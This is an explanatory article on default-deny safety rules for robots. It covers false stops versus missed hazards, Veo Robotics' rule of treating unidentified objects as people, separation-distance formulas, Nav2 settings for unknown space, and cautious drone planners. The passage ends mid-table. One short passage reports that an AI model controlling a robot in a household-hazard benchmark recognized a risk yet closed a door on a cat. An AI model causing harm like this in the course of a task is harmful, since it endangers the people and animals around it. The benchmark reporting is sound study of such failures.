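# Treating the unrecognized as forbidden: default-deny safety rules and robots that freeze

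## What it means for a robot to treat the unknown as forbidden

A default-deny safety rule forbids whatever a robot has not positively identified as allowed. Engineers use such rules for factory arms and mobile robots because a machine that works near people will eventually meet something its designers never thought of. The rule prevents some injuries, but it also makes robots stall, refuse work and block the way because of harmless things.

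A wheeled household robot, heavy enough to hurt someone, is crossing a kitchen to put plates in a cupboard, and a heap of cloth lies in its way. Its depth sensor registers something solid, about forty centimetres high, but the camera image doesn't match any class the robot can recognize. The heap could be laundry or a child hiding under a blanket. What the robot does next depends on how its designer decided it should treat things it can't identify.

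Under a default-permit rule, only recognized hazards restrict the robot, so it ignores the heap and drives straight on. Under a default-obstacle rule, the robot treats the heap as furniture, and its planner (the software that picks the route) steers around it at normal speed with a little clearance. Default-human is the form of default-deny that protects any unidentified object as if it were a person. Under this rule, the robot slows down well before the heap and stops if the kitchen is too narrow for it to keep its distance.

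| Rule | If the heap is laundry | If the heap is a child |
|---|---|---|
| Default-permit | The robot runs over some shirts | The robot runs into the child |
| Default-obstacle | The robot makes a short detour | The robot passes close by, and hits the child if she jumps up at the wrong moment |
| Default-human | The robot waits and the plates stay where they are | The robot waits and nobody gets hurt |

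A false stop is a stop, detour or refusal over something harmless. A missed hazard is a real person or danger that the robot fails to treat as one. Default-permit risks missed hazards, default-human risks false stops, and default-obstacle can produce either. The number of needless stops worth accepting to avoid one injury can be calculated, and it differs between a kitchen and a motorway.

### Unseen, unclassified, misclassified

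The robot in the kitchen has at least detected that something is there. The floor behind the kitchen island is unknown space, meaning that no sensor has confirmed it to be empty or occupied. A system that tracks people can easily confuse unknown space with empty space, because it outputs "no person detected" both for an open stretch of floor and for the area behind a pillar. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) added a check for hidden areas to a tracker built from several laser line scanners. Default-deny helps by counting space as free only after a sensor has observed it.

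The heap itself is an unrecognized entity, something the sensors register but the robot cannot assign to a known class. Default-deny helps here too, but only if the robot's image processing preserves the fact that something is there, which it often does not. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains, developers train an object detector to find the classes on a fixed list and to ignore everything else along with the background. The detector then discards every detection below a confidence threshold, which developers usually set to get the best score on test images of the listed classes. An unknown object can clear the threshold under a wrong name or be dropped altogether. If the heap scores weakly as "dog", it is removed from the list of objects even though the depth sensor still measures forty centimetres of it, and the robot unintentionally applies a default-permit rule. A default-deny rule therefore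 needs evidence of presence that does not pass through the classifier, such as a plain range measurement.

Suppose instead that the robot labels the blanket "laundry" with high confidence, and there is a child underneath. Default-deny cannot help here, however strict it is, because the robot has not marked anything as unidentified and so the rule is never triggered.

Detectors can label an unfamiliar object as one of their known classes. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows Faster R-CNN and PROSER labelling a goat as a cow, and a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse. The paper's own detector marks both animals as unknown. These are selected pictures, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

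A detector could be made to label more objects as unknown, but the uncertainty signal it needs is weak in the most dangerous cases, such as when a child is hidden under what looks like an ordinary blanket. One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to change its parameters slightly and see whether its answer changes. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that this can fail when an unknown input closely resembles a known class, because small changes to the parameters then make too little difference. The paper attributes this to the overlap between the classes rather than to the measure, and adds a second detection stage to deal with it.

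*Beyond Proposals* (2026) describes a related failure in its method, which makes the labels within one region of an image agree. If the evidence wrongly favours a known class, the method can suppress the "unknown" response and keep the wrong label. Crowded scenes, such as a child half buried in washing, make this worse because the method can group candidate detections from different objects into one cluster and mix their evidence.

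Erring in the other direction also has a drawback. The detector that got the goat and the giraffe right also raises false alarms, sometimes reporting an unknown object where there is none. Under a default-human rule, the robot treats each false alarm as a person.

A robot can still cause harm after it correctly recognizes a hazard. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which recognized a household risk but then closed a door and hit the cat when it had to carry out the task by controlling a robot. A rule against acting on unknown things would not prevent this failure, because the model recognized the risk but did not turn that knowledge into safe movement.

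### Fail-safe defaults

Default-deny comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was fail-safe defaults: a system should decide access by looking for a permission rather than a prohibition, and deny access if it finds no permission.

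They had two practical reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will think too little about some of its objects, and it is safer if those objects end up closed. Second, a faulty permission check tends to refuse people who should get in, and someone soon notices, whereas a faulty exclusion check tends to admit people who should stay out, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

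Both reasons apply fairly well to a kitchen robot. No designer can list everything that might lie on a floor. If the robot stops for laundry, people will notice the fault the same afternoon, but if it treats blankets as floor, the fault could go unnoticed for months, until the robot comes to a blanket with a child under it.

The analogy fails on the consequences of refusal. Refusing a file request usually does little harm, because the file stays unchanged and the user can ask an administrator. A halted robot still has weight and takes up space, and it may be standing in a doorway or holding a pan of hot oil. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use among the violations a secure system should prevent, but they had in mind an intruder who stops others from using the computer. A robot under default-deny can get in people's way without an intruder.

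Another difference is that a computer checks a password or similar credential against a record, whereas a robot has to infer from sensor data what a thing is. The child mislabelled as laundry is like an intruder with a valid password, because the check succeeds and the default never applies.

### Why "obstacle" and "person" are different defaults

The International Organization for Standardization's draft robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines an obstacle as a static or moving object or feature that obstructs the intended movement, so a child in the robot's way is also an obstacle. The two defaults differ in what they assume the thing might do next. A chair stays put, so the robot needs only enough clearance to pass it or stop short of it. A person may walk towards the robot while it is still braking, so the margin must also include how far the person could walk in that time.

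Factory practice puts numbers on this. Leaving out allowances for sensor error, the required distance is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the robot takes to react, T_s the time it takes to stop, and S_s the distance it travels while stopping. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, calculate 2.92 metres for a robot moving at 2.5 metres per second and a person approaching at 1.6. Their figures imply about one second for reacting and stopping together, so the person's possible approach accounts for 1.6 metres of the total. Without that term, 1.32 metres would do.

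Designers assume a person walks at 1.6 metres per second when no sensor can monitor the person's speed, and at 2.0 metres per second once the person is within half a metre, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a study of camera-based safety for factory robots.

A robot in a kitchen might move at 0.5 metres per second, take half a second to react and brake evenly over another half second. It would travel 0.25 metres while reacting and 0.125 while braking, so it needs a margin of 0.375 metres for an obstacle. For a person it needs another 1.6 metres to allow for their movement, or 1.975 in all. That allowance roughly doubled the margin in the factory example. Here it multiplies the margin by about five, because slowing the robot reduces the distance it travels but reduces the person's allowance only if it shortens the braking time. The default-human rule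 therefore increases the margin proportionally most for slow machines, and a small room may not have two metres of clearance.

It is debatable whether a home robot should use the factory figure. ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot cells (ISO, 2025), excludes household products and service robots that the public can access. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and ISO lists its second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. A child under a blanket probably cannot reach 1.6 metres per second within a second of waking up, but a designer who wants to use a lower speed needs evidence of how fast children come out from under blankets.

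It is safer for a robot to give the large margin without first having to recognize a person, because recognition can fail. Bricher and Müller tried four deep-learning methods of locating people and found that in certain poses recognition failed to identify a human body at all. A child curled up under cloth is likely to be harder to recognize than any of those poses. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, built a safety system whose laser scanners measure the position and velocity of "humans (or any moving objects)". This comes close to treating anything unrecognized as human, but the wording covers only things that move, which leaves out a heap lying still.

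### Standing still and getting stuck

When conditions are uncertain, a machine falls back to its safe state, which usually means standing still. Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, which makes safety systems for industrial robots, said in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that "a stationary robot is assumed to be safe." However, the safety-equipment maker Pilz says on its *fault tolerance* page that cutting the power is the right response only for machines that are safe without it. It warns that a hard stop may create further hazards and considers it outdated to rely on power removal alone.

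In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The test used a fixed arm, not a robot on wheels, but if the liquid were hot soup and a child were within reach, the quicker stop could be worse.

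A robot freezes when it fails to proceed because its safety rule or planner rejects every useful action, even though a safe one exists. Waiting because every movement would endanger someone is correct behavior and does not count as freezing.

Sometimes the planner finds no acceptable path. Researchers studying robots in crowds named this the "freezing robot problem", and *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that a complete standstill is only its extreme form. The paper cites one experiment in which performance got three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which literal freezing began only at 0.55. So much of the loss can come from robots that are still moving, but too cautiously. In the kitchen, a two-metre margin around the heap may close off the whole floor even though the robot could safely creep past along the far counter.

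A robot can also freeze in a protective stop that does not clear. ISO's draft vocabulary describes a protective stop as an interruption that lets motion cease for safeguarding and keeps the program's logic so that the robot can restart easily. This works well when the cause goes away, and most such stops end because a person walks off. A default-human rule gives an unrecognized heap of laundry the same protection as a person, but the heap stays where it is, so the stop continues.

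The robot may also refuse the task before it starts. *CATWAY* (2026) gives a home robot written safety rules, including a ban on carrying out instructions that foreseeably damage the home, and also lets it ask the user, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" Asking is often better than refusing, but this question clears up doubts about the instruction and doesn't help the robot identify the heap. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to find the missing fact. It should treat an unresolved fact as unknown, not as safe, then look from another angle or ask, and keep the restriction or postpone the movement if the doubt remains. In most kitchens, asking "Is anyone under that blanket?" would resolve the doubt. They add that rejecting a task does not control motion already under way, as when a robot gives up halfway across the floor while carrying plates.

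## A factory cell where anything unidentified counts as a person

Factories have traditionally kept large robot arms in metal cages, because an arm can badly injure anyone within its reach. Without the cage, sensors have to establish where people are. Vu, Denenberg and colleagues (2018) applied the default-human rule in *Dynamically determining and monitoring workspace safe zones using semantic representations of workpieces*, a patent application by the founders of Veo Robotics and two co-inventors. They claimed a system "identifying, as human" any detected item that is not part of the robot, not a workpiece (the thing the robot is working on) and not otherwise recognized. The application describes a design but doesn't show that any factory used it.

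### Proving that space is empty

Several depth sensors point into the robot's cell, the area where it works, from fixed positions. Each measures the distance to the nearest surface along many rays. A computer divides the cell into small cubes called voxels, five centimetres across in the application's example, and labels each one occupied, unoccupied or unknown. The labelled voxels form a three-dimensional map called an occupancy grid. At that size, a cell four metres square and two and a half metres high contains 320,000 voxels.

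Suppose a ray leaves a sensor near the ceiling and hits a crate. The voxels between the sensor and the crate are unoccupied, because the ray passed through them. The voxel where the ray ends is occupied. The crate hides every voxel farther along the ray, so those voxels are unknown until a sensor has a clear line of sight to them.

A ray that returns no signal is harder to interpret, because a surface that reflects poorly, or that the ray meets at a shallow angle, can produce the same reading as a clear path. The system therefore counts a voxel as empty only if the sensor detects something further along the same ray. Vu and colleagues suggest tilting the sensors downwards so that most rays end at the floor if nothing is in the way. A companion application, *Detecting and classifying workspace regions for safety monitoring* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2018), specifies that when the signal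 is too weak, every voxel along the ray starts out as unknown.

Clara Vu gave Automation World the example of dark fabric, which infrared sensors may fail to detect. A simpler system could mistake a worker in a black jacket for empty space. But the jacket blocks the view of the floor, so under the Veo rule the space stays unknown and the robot keeps away from it.

The computer then combines the sensors' readings. In the basic design, one clear view is enough to confirm that a voxel is empty, but some versions require two. The second view protects against a single faulty reading but leaves more unknown space wherever only one sensor can see. Shackleford and colleagues had already added a check for hidden areas to a system that tracked people. The Veo design starts with that check, and no voxel counts as free until a ray has passed through it.

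### Deciding what is not a person

Next, the system groups neighbouring occupied voxels into objects. It has to recognize the robot first, because otherwise the robot's own arm would count as an unidentified object and stop it permanently. The computer takes the joint positions from the robot's controller, builds a model of the arm in that pose and removes the matching points from the sensor data. If the controller reports the wrong position, part of the real arm remains in the data as a foreign object beside the robot, and the robot stops. The default therefore catches some faults in the robot's position readings.

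The system can also record fixed equipment at start-up and subtract it from later measurements. This assumes the cell contains no intruding objects at that moment. If someone is standing motionless in it, the system could record them as part of the background.

The system can exempt a workpiece in one of two ways. It can match the object accurately to a stored model, such as a set of images or a three-dimensional shape, or it can use the place where the object entered. For instance, anything that arrives on a certain conveyor belt is eligible to count as a workpiece, and the system tracks it from there. While the robot is holding a workpiece, the workpiece must move with the gripper. A person riding in on the belt could also qualify as a workpiece, so Vu and colleagues suggest forbidding people to sit on conveyors, which protects them only if staff obey the rule.

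Both methods work without the computer recognizing a human body. A forgotten toolbox and a worker crouching under a tarpaulin both count as people because the computer can't identify them as anything else. The heap of cloth from the kitchen would count as a person too, whatever was underneath. In a commercial laundry, though, heaps of cloth are the workpieces, so a heap with a person inside might match the stored model and not count as a person.

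The application also allows learned classifiers but makes them err towards "human". Several classifiers examine each object, and the system treats the object as a person if any of them identifies it as one. An object can also keep that status until enough readings have ruled out a person. Vu and colleagues say that this approach "identifies things that are definitely not humans".

The rule makes missed people rarer but false alarms more common, as an invented example shows. If three classifiers each miss one person in 100, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same person once in a million cases. But if each also mistakes 5 workpieces in 100 for people, at least one will raise a false alarm for about 14 workpieces in 100. The one-in-a-million figure is optimistic because an unusual posture could cause all three classifiers to miss the same person. Vu and colleagues recommend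 classifiers that use different image properties, and sensors that provide both 2D and 3D images, to make shared errors less likely.

### The distance a person gets

The application applies speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps far enough from people to stop before it touches anyone. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the full formula for that distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers:

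S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h, S_r and S_s are the person's movement, the robot's movement while reacting and its stopping distance, as in the simpler formula given earlier. C allows for a body part that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

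ISO (2016) still lists the specification as current, though due for revision. ISO has moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, which has a clause on speed and separation monitoring and an annex on the separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

For example, a robot might move at 1 metre per second, take 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and travel 0.2 metres while stopping. C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 metres, and a person could approach at 1.6 metres per second.

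| Part of the distance | Object counted as a person | Object known to be static |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting: 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Allowances | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Total | 1.3 m | 0.5 m |

All else equal, identifying the object as static shortens the required distance by 0.8 metres. The circle the robot must avoid around a small object shrinks from 5.3 to 0.8 square metres. In practice the reduction could be slightly larger, because a crate doesn't reach out, so the robot needs less of the allowance C.

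The robot can also slow down instead of stopping. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a version of the formula that takes the stopping distance as half the robot's speed times its stopping time, which also gives 1.3 metres in the example. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.1 seconds, and the required distance falls to about 0.56 metres. The robot could then keep working at a quarter of its original speed with a forgotten toolbox 0.6 metres away.

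Vu and colleagues include this kind of slowing in their design. In one version, the maximum speed rises with the square root of the distance to the nearest object, because a robot braking at a constant rate needs four times the distance to stop from twice the speed. They also drop the extra margin for objects known to be static.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a different way to shorten the distance. They multiply S_h by a factor T, which is 1 for a human and 0 for anything else, and use a thermal camera to set T. An object counts as human if the warmest point in view exceeds 24 °C, and as a machine otherwise. This reverses the default, because a person has to show up as warm to get the full margin. In their tests, a camera with a narrow field of view could distinguish a person from the background at up to four metres, but one with a wide field of view could do so only up to two, so a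 worker three metres from it could count as a machine.

They also suggest letting T be the probability that the object is human. If that probability is 10 percent, the distance in the example becomes 0.58 metres. A person could still cover the full 0.8 metres while the robot reacts and stops, so that distance would be too short. Averaging the two cases may be reasonable for estimating costs, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot stops in time.

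### Three concessions to usefulness

Without exceptions, the default-human rule would stop the robot for specks of sensor noise and shadows cast by its own arm. Vu and colleagues relax the rule in three places, and each exception brings back some risk of missing a hazard.

The system can discard groups of voxels that are too small to contain a person. Such groups can arise from the way it calculates occupied and hidden space, and they would otherwise cause false stops. But a robot can also injure a worker's hand, and a hand 20 centimetres long, 10 wide and 5 thick fills only eight voxels. Normally the sensors also detect the arm and body, so the hand belongs to a much larger group. If a machine hides the rest of the worker, the system might discard the hand as noise unless it counts the hidden space next to the hand as part of the group.

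Vu and colleagues also make a concession for unknown space, because treating all of it as occupied would be safe but can be "overly conservative". They label unknown space "potentially occupied" if a person could have reached it. An unknown voxel gets this label if it lies next to an entrance, an occupied voxel or another potentially occupied voxel. The label spreads through hidden space about as fast as a person could move, and it stays on each voxel until a sensor detects that the voxel is empty. The robot treats labelled voxels as occupied and can disregard other unknown space. The application also mentions probabilistic updates as another way to decide each voxel's state.

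At 1.6 metres per second, the label advances 5.3 centimetres, or about one voxel, between frames on a sensor that records 30 per second. If the swinging arm briefly hides a two-metre strip of floor with an entrance at one end, the label takes 1.25 seconds to reach the far end. If the arm has moved on by then, the sensors detect that the strip is empty again, and the robot never has to stop because of the far end.

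The risk is that someone moves faster than the label spreads. A person running in at three metres per second would reach the far end in 0.67 seconds, while the system still classified it as clear. Vu and colleagues point out that people can raise an arm faster than they can walk, so a single speed is not enough.

Read literally, the rule also lets the voxels occupied by the robot's own arm spread the label into the arm's shadow, which would defeat the purpose. A working version presumably exempts recognized machinery. But then a mechanic already crouching behind a machine when the system started might never get the label, because no one had entered since.

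Other descriptions of the technology are stricter about hidden space. *Workspace safety monitoring and equipment control* (2018), an international application for the same design, describes a system that treats hidden volumes that could contain a human as if they did. Vu told Automation World that Veo's product, FreeMove, treated unknown space as occupied until it could determine otherwise. She explained that someone might be reaching into a spot near the robot that no sensor could see at that moment.

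The last concession lets a worker restart the robot. When the system loses track of whether an object is a workpiece, it falls back to its safe state. A worker at a control in a safe part of the cell can then confirm that no foreign objects are present and let the system resume. Workers can also mark a new object, such as a stack of boxes, as safe. The robot will still avoid hitting the boxes, but it no longer allows for the possibility of them moving towards it.

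This shifts the decision to someone whose view may also be blocked, perhaps by the same machine that blocked the sensors. A worker who has cleared dozens of false stops will probably check less carefully the next time, even without trying to defeat the safeguard. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on preventing people from being trapped in the guarded space and on unexpected restarts. Marking the boxes as safe creates a longer-lasting risk, because someone could later crouch against the stack and be indistinguishable from it in the sensor data.

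### What became of FreeMove

Veo Robotics released FreeMove as a certified safety system. In *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®*, Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg reported that the testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified it under ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. They wrote that its computer could tell "what could be a human and what definitely isn't", which fits the logic of the patent application. According to Veo, the system supported up to eight sensors and let customers exempt large objects such as workpieces from triggering stops.

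These descriptions don't establish that FreeMove used every step of the 2018 design or show how often it stopped unnecessarily. The launch announcement promised fewer "nuisance faults" but gave no figures.

In July 2024 Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots, bought substantially all of Veo's assets for $8.7 million. Symbotic (2024) said it would integrate FreeMove into its warehouse system. Crowe (2024) reported in *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* that Veo had raised $57 million and that its three founders had moved to Symbotic. Neither Symbotic nor Crowe attributes the low price to excessive stopping, so the sale is little evidence of how well the default-human rule worked.

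### Recognizing people, with motion as a backup

A more recent prototype, from Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a joint project of two German research institutes, uses cameras and a learned detector to find people and distinguish them from automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that carry parts around a factory. The robot does not slow down for carts. It runs at full speed when a person is in the outermost of three zones, slows if a person enters the middle one and stops if a person enters the innermost.

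Fraunhofer adds a conventional motion detector to catch people the learned detector might miss, such as someone partly hidden or wearing protective gear. It responds to movement, so it needs no list of object classes.

The two systems differ most in how they treat something unfamiliar and motionless. In the Veo design, a worker who has collapsed under a tarpaulin still counts as a person, because the system has not identified the shape as anything else. In PROTECT, the learned detector might not recognize the worker, and the motion detector would have no movement to detect. The danger is smaller if the motion detector registered the worker entering and the system keeps a record of that, but not if it responds only to current movement.

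Carts create another problem because they also move. The robot can keep its speed near a cart only if recognizing the cart overrides the motion alarm. A worker walking close beside the cart might then depend on the learned detector alone for protection.

In return, PROTECT should produce fewer false stops. A pallet left near the robot needn't slow it, and no one has to register every harmless object in advance. But certification is unresolved. Fraunhofer describes the safety of AI components as an open issue, and its researchers discussed the prototype with industry and certification bodies at a workshop at the end of 2025. Veo's founders had avoided this difficulty with an approach that they said could be shown, unlike machine-learning methods, to default to safe conclusions in ambiguous situations.

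### Why the policy suits a factory

A factory can decide in advance what belongs in a cell. A robot that stacks boxes may handle only a few kinds of box, so engineers can store a model of each one and have the system treat everything else as a person. If a new product arrives, they can add another model before production starts. A household would need a list covering every toy, bag and item of clothing, and it would soon be out of date.

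Fixed sensors help as well, because engineers can place them to cover one another's blind spots. In Vu and colleagues' system, the computer checks whether the sensors can monitor every approach and keeps the machine off if they can't. If someone knocks a sensor out of place, its readings no longer match the stored layout and the robot stops. A wheeled robot carries its sensors, so the hidden areas change whenever it moves. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of robots moving about on mobile platforms.

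The standard also assumes that the operators are working adults. An employer can train them to stay off the conveyor and to inspect the cell before restarting the robot, but a parent can't rely on a toddler to do either.

A factory arm bolted to the floor is normally safe when it stands still. A false stop wastes production time, which the factory can measure and weigh against the expense of better sensors or more stored models. But if the arm has already pinned someone against a machine, standing still keeps them trapped.

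## Mapping robots that treat unseen space as blocked

A mobile robot may start in a building it has never mapped, and the space it can count as free changes as it moves. Many such robots track that space in an occupancy grid, as the Veo design does for a factory cell.

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the method at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, for a robot that measured distances with sonar. A sonar beam is wide, so an echo shows an object's distance but only its rough direction. One echo isn't enough to tell whether a cell is occupied, so the robot has to combine many.

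### How evidence adds up in a cell

In the version that later became standard, each cell has a probability p of being occupied, which the software stores as log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

An unobserved cell starts at p = 0.5, where L is zero. Each new reading that covers the cell adds its own log-odds:

L_new = L_old + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of occupancy that the reading would imply by itself. A reading with q = 0.7 adds 0.847 to L, which raises a new cell's probability from 0.5 to 0.7. A second identical reading raises L to 1.695 and the probability to about 0.845, and a third raises the probability to about 0.93. A reading with q = 0.3 subtracts 0.847 from L.

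Two "occupied" readings and two "free" readings therefore cancel out, and the cell returns to exactly 0.5. A cell at 0.5 may never have been covered by a sensor, or it may have received conflicting readings, perhaps because someone walked through. To tell these cases apart, the software would also have to store how many readings each cell has received.

Adding log-odds is valid only if the errors in different readings are independent. Suppose a sensor fails to pick up a dark chair leg ten times in a row from the same spot, and each reading implies a 0.3 probability that the cell is occupied. Adding the log-odds lowers that probability to about 0.0002, even though the ten readings repeat the same mistake.

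The grid also doesn't record what is in a cell. ROS Wiki's *costmap 2d* page, which documents an older navigation package, gives the example of a table and a shoe, which produce cells with identical cost if they are at the same position on the floor plan. The heap of laundry and the child under the blanket would also produce identical cells. A robot that treats unseen space as blocked therefore applies default-deny to space, but it applies a default-obstacle rule to whatever it finds there.

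### What Nav2 does with unknown cells

Nav2 is the navigation software for ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for building robots. It converts occupancy information into a costmap, a grid that gives each cell a value for how strongly the robot should avoid travelling through it. According to Nav2's description, the costmap combines layers of data, such as a stored map and current sensor observations, then inflates the obstacles by a radius based on the robot's footprint. Nav2's tutorials show how to add a layer that uses semantic segmentation, which labels the parts of a camera image by class. This layer can add information about what objects are, but that information comes from a classifier, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

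Inflation widens every wall on the map by the robot's radius so that the planner can treat the robot as a single point. The centre of a round robot 50 centimetres across can't get closer than 25 centimetres to a wall, so the software widens each wall by 25 centimetres. An 80-centimetre doorway then leaves a strip 30 centimetres wide for the robot's centre. If the designer adds another 15 centimetres of margin on each side, the strip disappears, and the planner can't find a route through the doorway even though the robot would fit.

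Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* tutorial lists the values for cells in a stored map as 0 for free, 100 for occupied and −1 for unknown. In the default mode, the software marks each pixel in the map image as occupied if its darkness is at or above an upper threshold, free if it is at or below a lower one, and unknown if it is in between. A cell with weak or conflicting evidence therefore gets the same label as one that no sensor has covered.

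The costmap and planner settings determine whether that label restricts the robot. The values below come from Nav2's *Costmap 2D* page and its *configuring navfn* page, which covers NavFn, one of the available planners.

| Setting | Default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| `track_unknown_space` (costmap) | false | Unknown space counts as free |
| `unknown_cost_value` (costmap) | 255 | The cost of unknown space, if the costmap tracks it |
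| `trinary_costmap` (costmap) | true | The costmap reads a map as free, occupied or unknown only |
| `allow_unknown` (NavFn) | true | The planner may route through unknown space |

With these defaults, Nav2 applies a default-permit rule to unknown space. A designer who wants default-deny has to turn on tracking of unknown space and forbid the planner to use unknown cells. Changing the planner alone would achieve little, because the costmap would already have marked those cells as free. The permissive default is useful because it lets a robot with an incomplete map plan a route to a place beyond the mapped area and correct the route as its sensors find obstacles.

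### Optimism, pessimism and stopping distance

In *FLAP*, a planner for drones, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it optimistic to assume that all unknown space is free and pessimistic to assume that it is occupied or dangerous. An optimistic planner is quick and keeps the robot moving towards its goal, but it can send the robot into something its sensors have not yet detected. A pessimistic planner prevents that collision but may leave the robot stuck because it treats free space as blocked.

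Pessimism also limits speed, because the robot must always be able to stop inside space that its sensors have already confirmed to be free. While the robot reacts for a time t, it keeps moving at speed v and covers a distance vt. It then brakes at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The clear distance d ahead of it must be at least the sum:

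d ≥ vt + v²/2a

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If the robot brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds, 0.3 metres of clear view permits a speed of 0.6 metres per second, one metre permits about 1.23, and three metres about 2.26. Going from 0.3 metres to one metre more than triples the view but only about doubles the permitted speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same condition, with a fixed safety margin in place of the reaction distance.

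The formula is enough only for things that stay still. For a person, the robot must also allow for walking, as factory robots do. More generally, a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it, depending on the robot's speed, heading, and ability to brake and steer, and on the obstacle's own motion (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

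### Keeping a braking path in reserve

A planner that stays within known space must end each path with a stop before the edge of that space. The next plan usually extends the path before the robot gets there, but the required stop still limits the robot's speed earlier on the path. An older method relaxed this speed limit without letting the robot enter unobserved space.

*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and How, 2019) computes two paths at every step. The first runs towards the goal and may cross unknown space. The second branches off while the drone is still in known space and brakes to a stop without leaving it. The drone follows the first path only as far as the branching point. If it finds a new pair of paths before then, using the latest sensor data, it switches to those, and otherwise it takes the braking path. The drone still has to be able to stop from the branching point, but the braking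 path can swerve to wherever there is room instead of following the route to the goal.

Their drone reached 3.6 metres per second in unknown, cluttered surroundings. In an extended version, Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) reported flying at 7.8 metres per second and driving a ground robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second.

The reserve path keeps the drone from crashing, but it doesn't help the drone find out what lies ahead. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method as a baseline for their tests and placed a drone with a forward-facing camera under a large obstacle, with its goal directly above. The fast path kept pointing straight up into space the camera couldn't cover. The drone kept falling back on a reserve path that barely moved it, so it stayed under the obstacle.

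### How a cautious planner gets stuck

At a blind corner, a robot that stays close to the inside wall has only a short stretch of confirmed free space ahead, so it must slow down. If its camera keeps pointing straight ahead, the cells around the corner may stay unknown, and the robot stops at the edge of what it has observed. Taking the corner wide or turning the camera would reveal those cells, but a planner that only searches for a path through free cells doesn't account for that benefit.

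The robot reaches a dead end when unknown cells enclose the free space around it. The planner then reports that there is no route. The building may have a route that the map doesn't show, but the report will not change unless the robot moves somewhere it can observe something new.

The robot can even be stuck before it starts. In the simulations in *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which presents another drone planner, the drone needs a box of free space extending half a metre to each side and 0.3 metres up and down. That box contains 847 map cells, each ten centimetres wide. The drone's camera faces forward, so when the drone switches on, more than half of those cells are beside or behind its view. A strict rule treats these unseen cells as blocked, so the drone's own position is forbidden and no permitted path can begin there.

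Designers get around this with an exception. Yuan and colleagues assume that the planner starts from a position whose surroundings are already certified as free, and Zhang and colleagues initialize a patch of known space around the drone. Someone has to make sure the assumption is true, and it might not be if a household robot reboots in a kitchen with a toddler sitting behind it.

### Looking first

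Recent planners deal with these traps by treating an unknown cell as something to inspect. FLAP divides each planned path at the boundary between known and unknown space. It picks a point slightly beyond the boundary and adds a penalty if the sensor won't have that point in view in time. The penalty grows as the drone approaches the speed at which it could no longer stop before the boundary. The drone can then slow down or take a small detour for a better view, and it often takes the detour while keeping its speed.

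Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated winding corridor. The drone had a top speed of 3 metres per second and a forward-facing depth camera with a horizontal view of about 78 degrees. FLAP reached the goal in 40.17 seconds. A pessimistic planner took 74.51 seconds because it repeatedly flew to a viewpoint in known space, stopped, looked and planned again. The routes were almost the same length, 73.4 and 73.1 metres, so nearly all the extra time came from slowing down and stopping. RAPTOR, an earlier planner that also tries to improve the drone's view, took 48.43 seconds, but near the start it hit an obstacle that had not yet come into the camera's view.

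They also tested a laser scanner that covers all horizontal directions, narrowing its vertical view in several steps and running the corridor ten times at each setting. The baselines were the rebuilt version of FASTER and a newer planner, SUPER, which also keeps a backup path.

| Vertical view | FLAP | Rebuilt FASTER | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 10 of 10, 40.8 s | 10 of 10, 44.4 s | 10 of 10, 41.9 s |
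| 30° | 10 of 10, 51.8 s | 10 of 10, 55.1 s | 0 of 10 |
| 10° | 10 of 10, 69.9 s | 10 of 10, 85.7 s | 0 of 10 |
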